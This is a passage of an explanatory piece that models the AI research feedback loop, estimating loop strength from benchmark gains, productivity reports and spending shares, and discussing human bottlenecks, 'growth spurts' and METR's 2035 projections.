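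A rough check suggests that it adds less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to only about 9% per point. They also expect the figure to be rising.

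At 9% a point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another 56% as large, then another 56% as large as that, and so on. Including the original improvement, these add up to about 2.3 times its size. So a loop that can't sustain itself can still more than double the progress a laboratory gets from hiring people and buying chips.

Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" as one reason the loop might weaken, since people would then remain a bottleneck, but they leave the modelling of taste to future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it. Their measured rate means that each point on the index makes a unit of experiment compute about 15% more productive. With this addition, the strength of the loop is

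$$L = 6.5 \times (0.151\,e + \gamma\,a)$$

where *e* is the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI, *a* is the share that goes on running AI researchers, and γ is how much more work those researchers do for each extra point. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Spending on people doesn't appear in the formula because a more capable model doesn't make that part of research more productive.

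| Share spent on experiments | γ | Strength with nothing spent on people | Strength with a third spent on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.47 | 0.82 |

The loop sustains itself in every row when no spending goes to people, but when a third does, the loop sustains itself only if γ is high and experiments take a small share. Jaffe and Sherburn find that, with a third spent on people, the loop can't sustain itself for any γ in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

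Spending a third on people makes such a difference because the fully automated loop's strength isn't far above the threshold of 1. If that spending reduces the other two shares by the same proportion, the loop loses a third of its strength, so it would have to start above 1.5 to stay above 1. The fully automated figures may also be too high. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste, and if it does, the formula counts some of taste's benefit twice.

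A third is a realistic share to consider, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models, though training cost isn't quite the same as all research spending. There is almost no public information on what laboratories spend on data, which would include outside raters' wages.

The share of spending that goes to people also won't stay fixed. If AI can do what the remaining people do, laboratories will spend less on people and the feedback loop will get stronger. If research needs human judgment that AI can't replace, cheaper AI work will make that judgment more valuable. Laboratories would then compete for the few people who have it, and the share spent on them could rise as models improve. That would weaken the loop just as the rest of the research became automated.

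Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect in the algorithms themselves. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute by a factor of 100 would cut the total by just under half, and further work on it would save almost nothing more. They call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A model with excellent experimental taste but poor problem selection could cause one by quickly using up the gains available on the problems people had given it.

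Progress could still be fast by ordinary standards. METR's simpler model predicts that, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, AI research will produce 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035, and software will be 1,000 to 100 million times as efficient. It reaches those figures without full automation, so people would still be doing some of the work.
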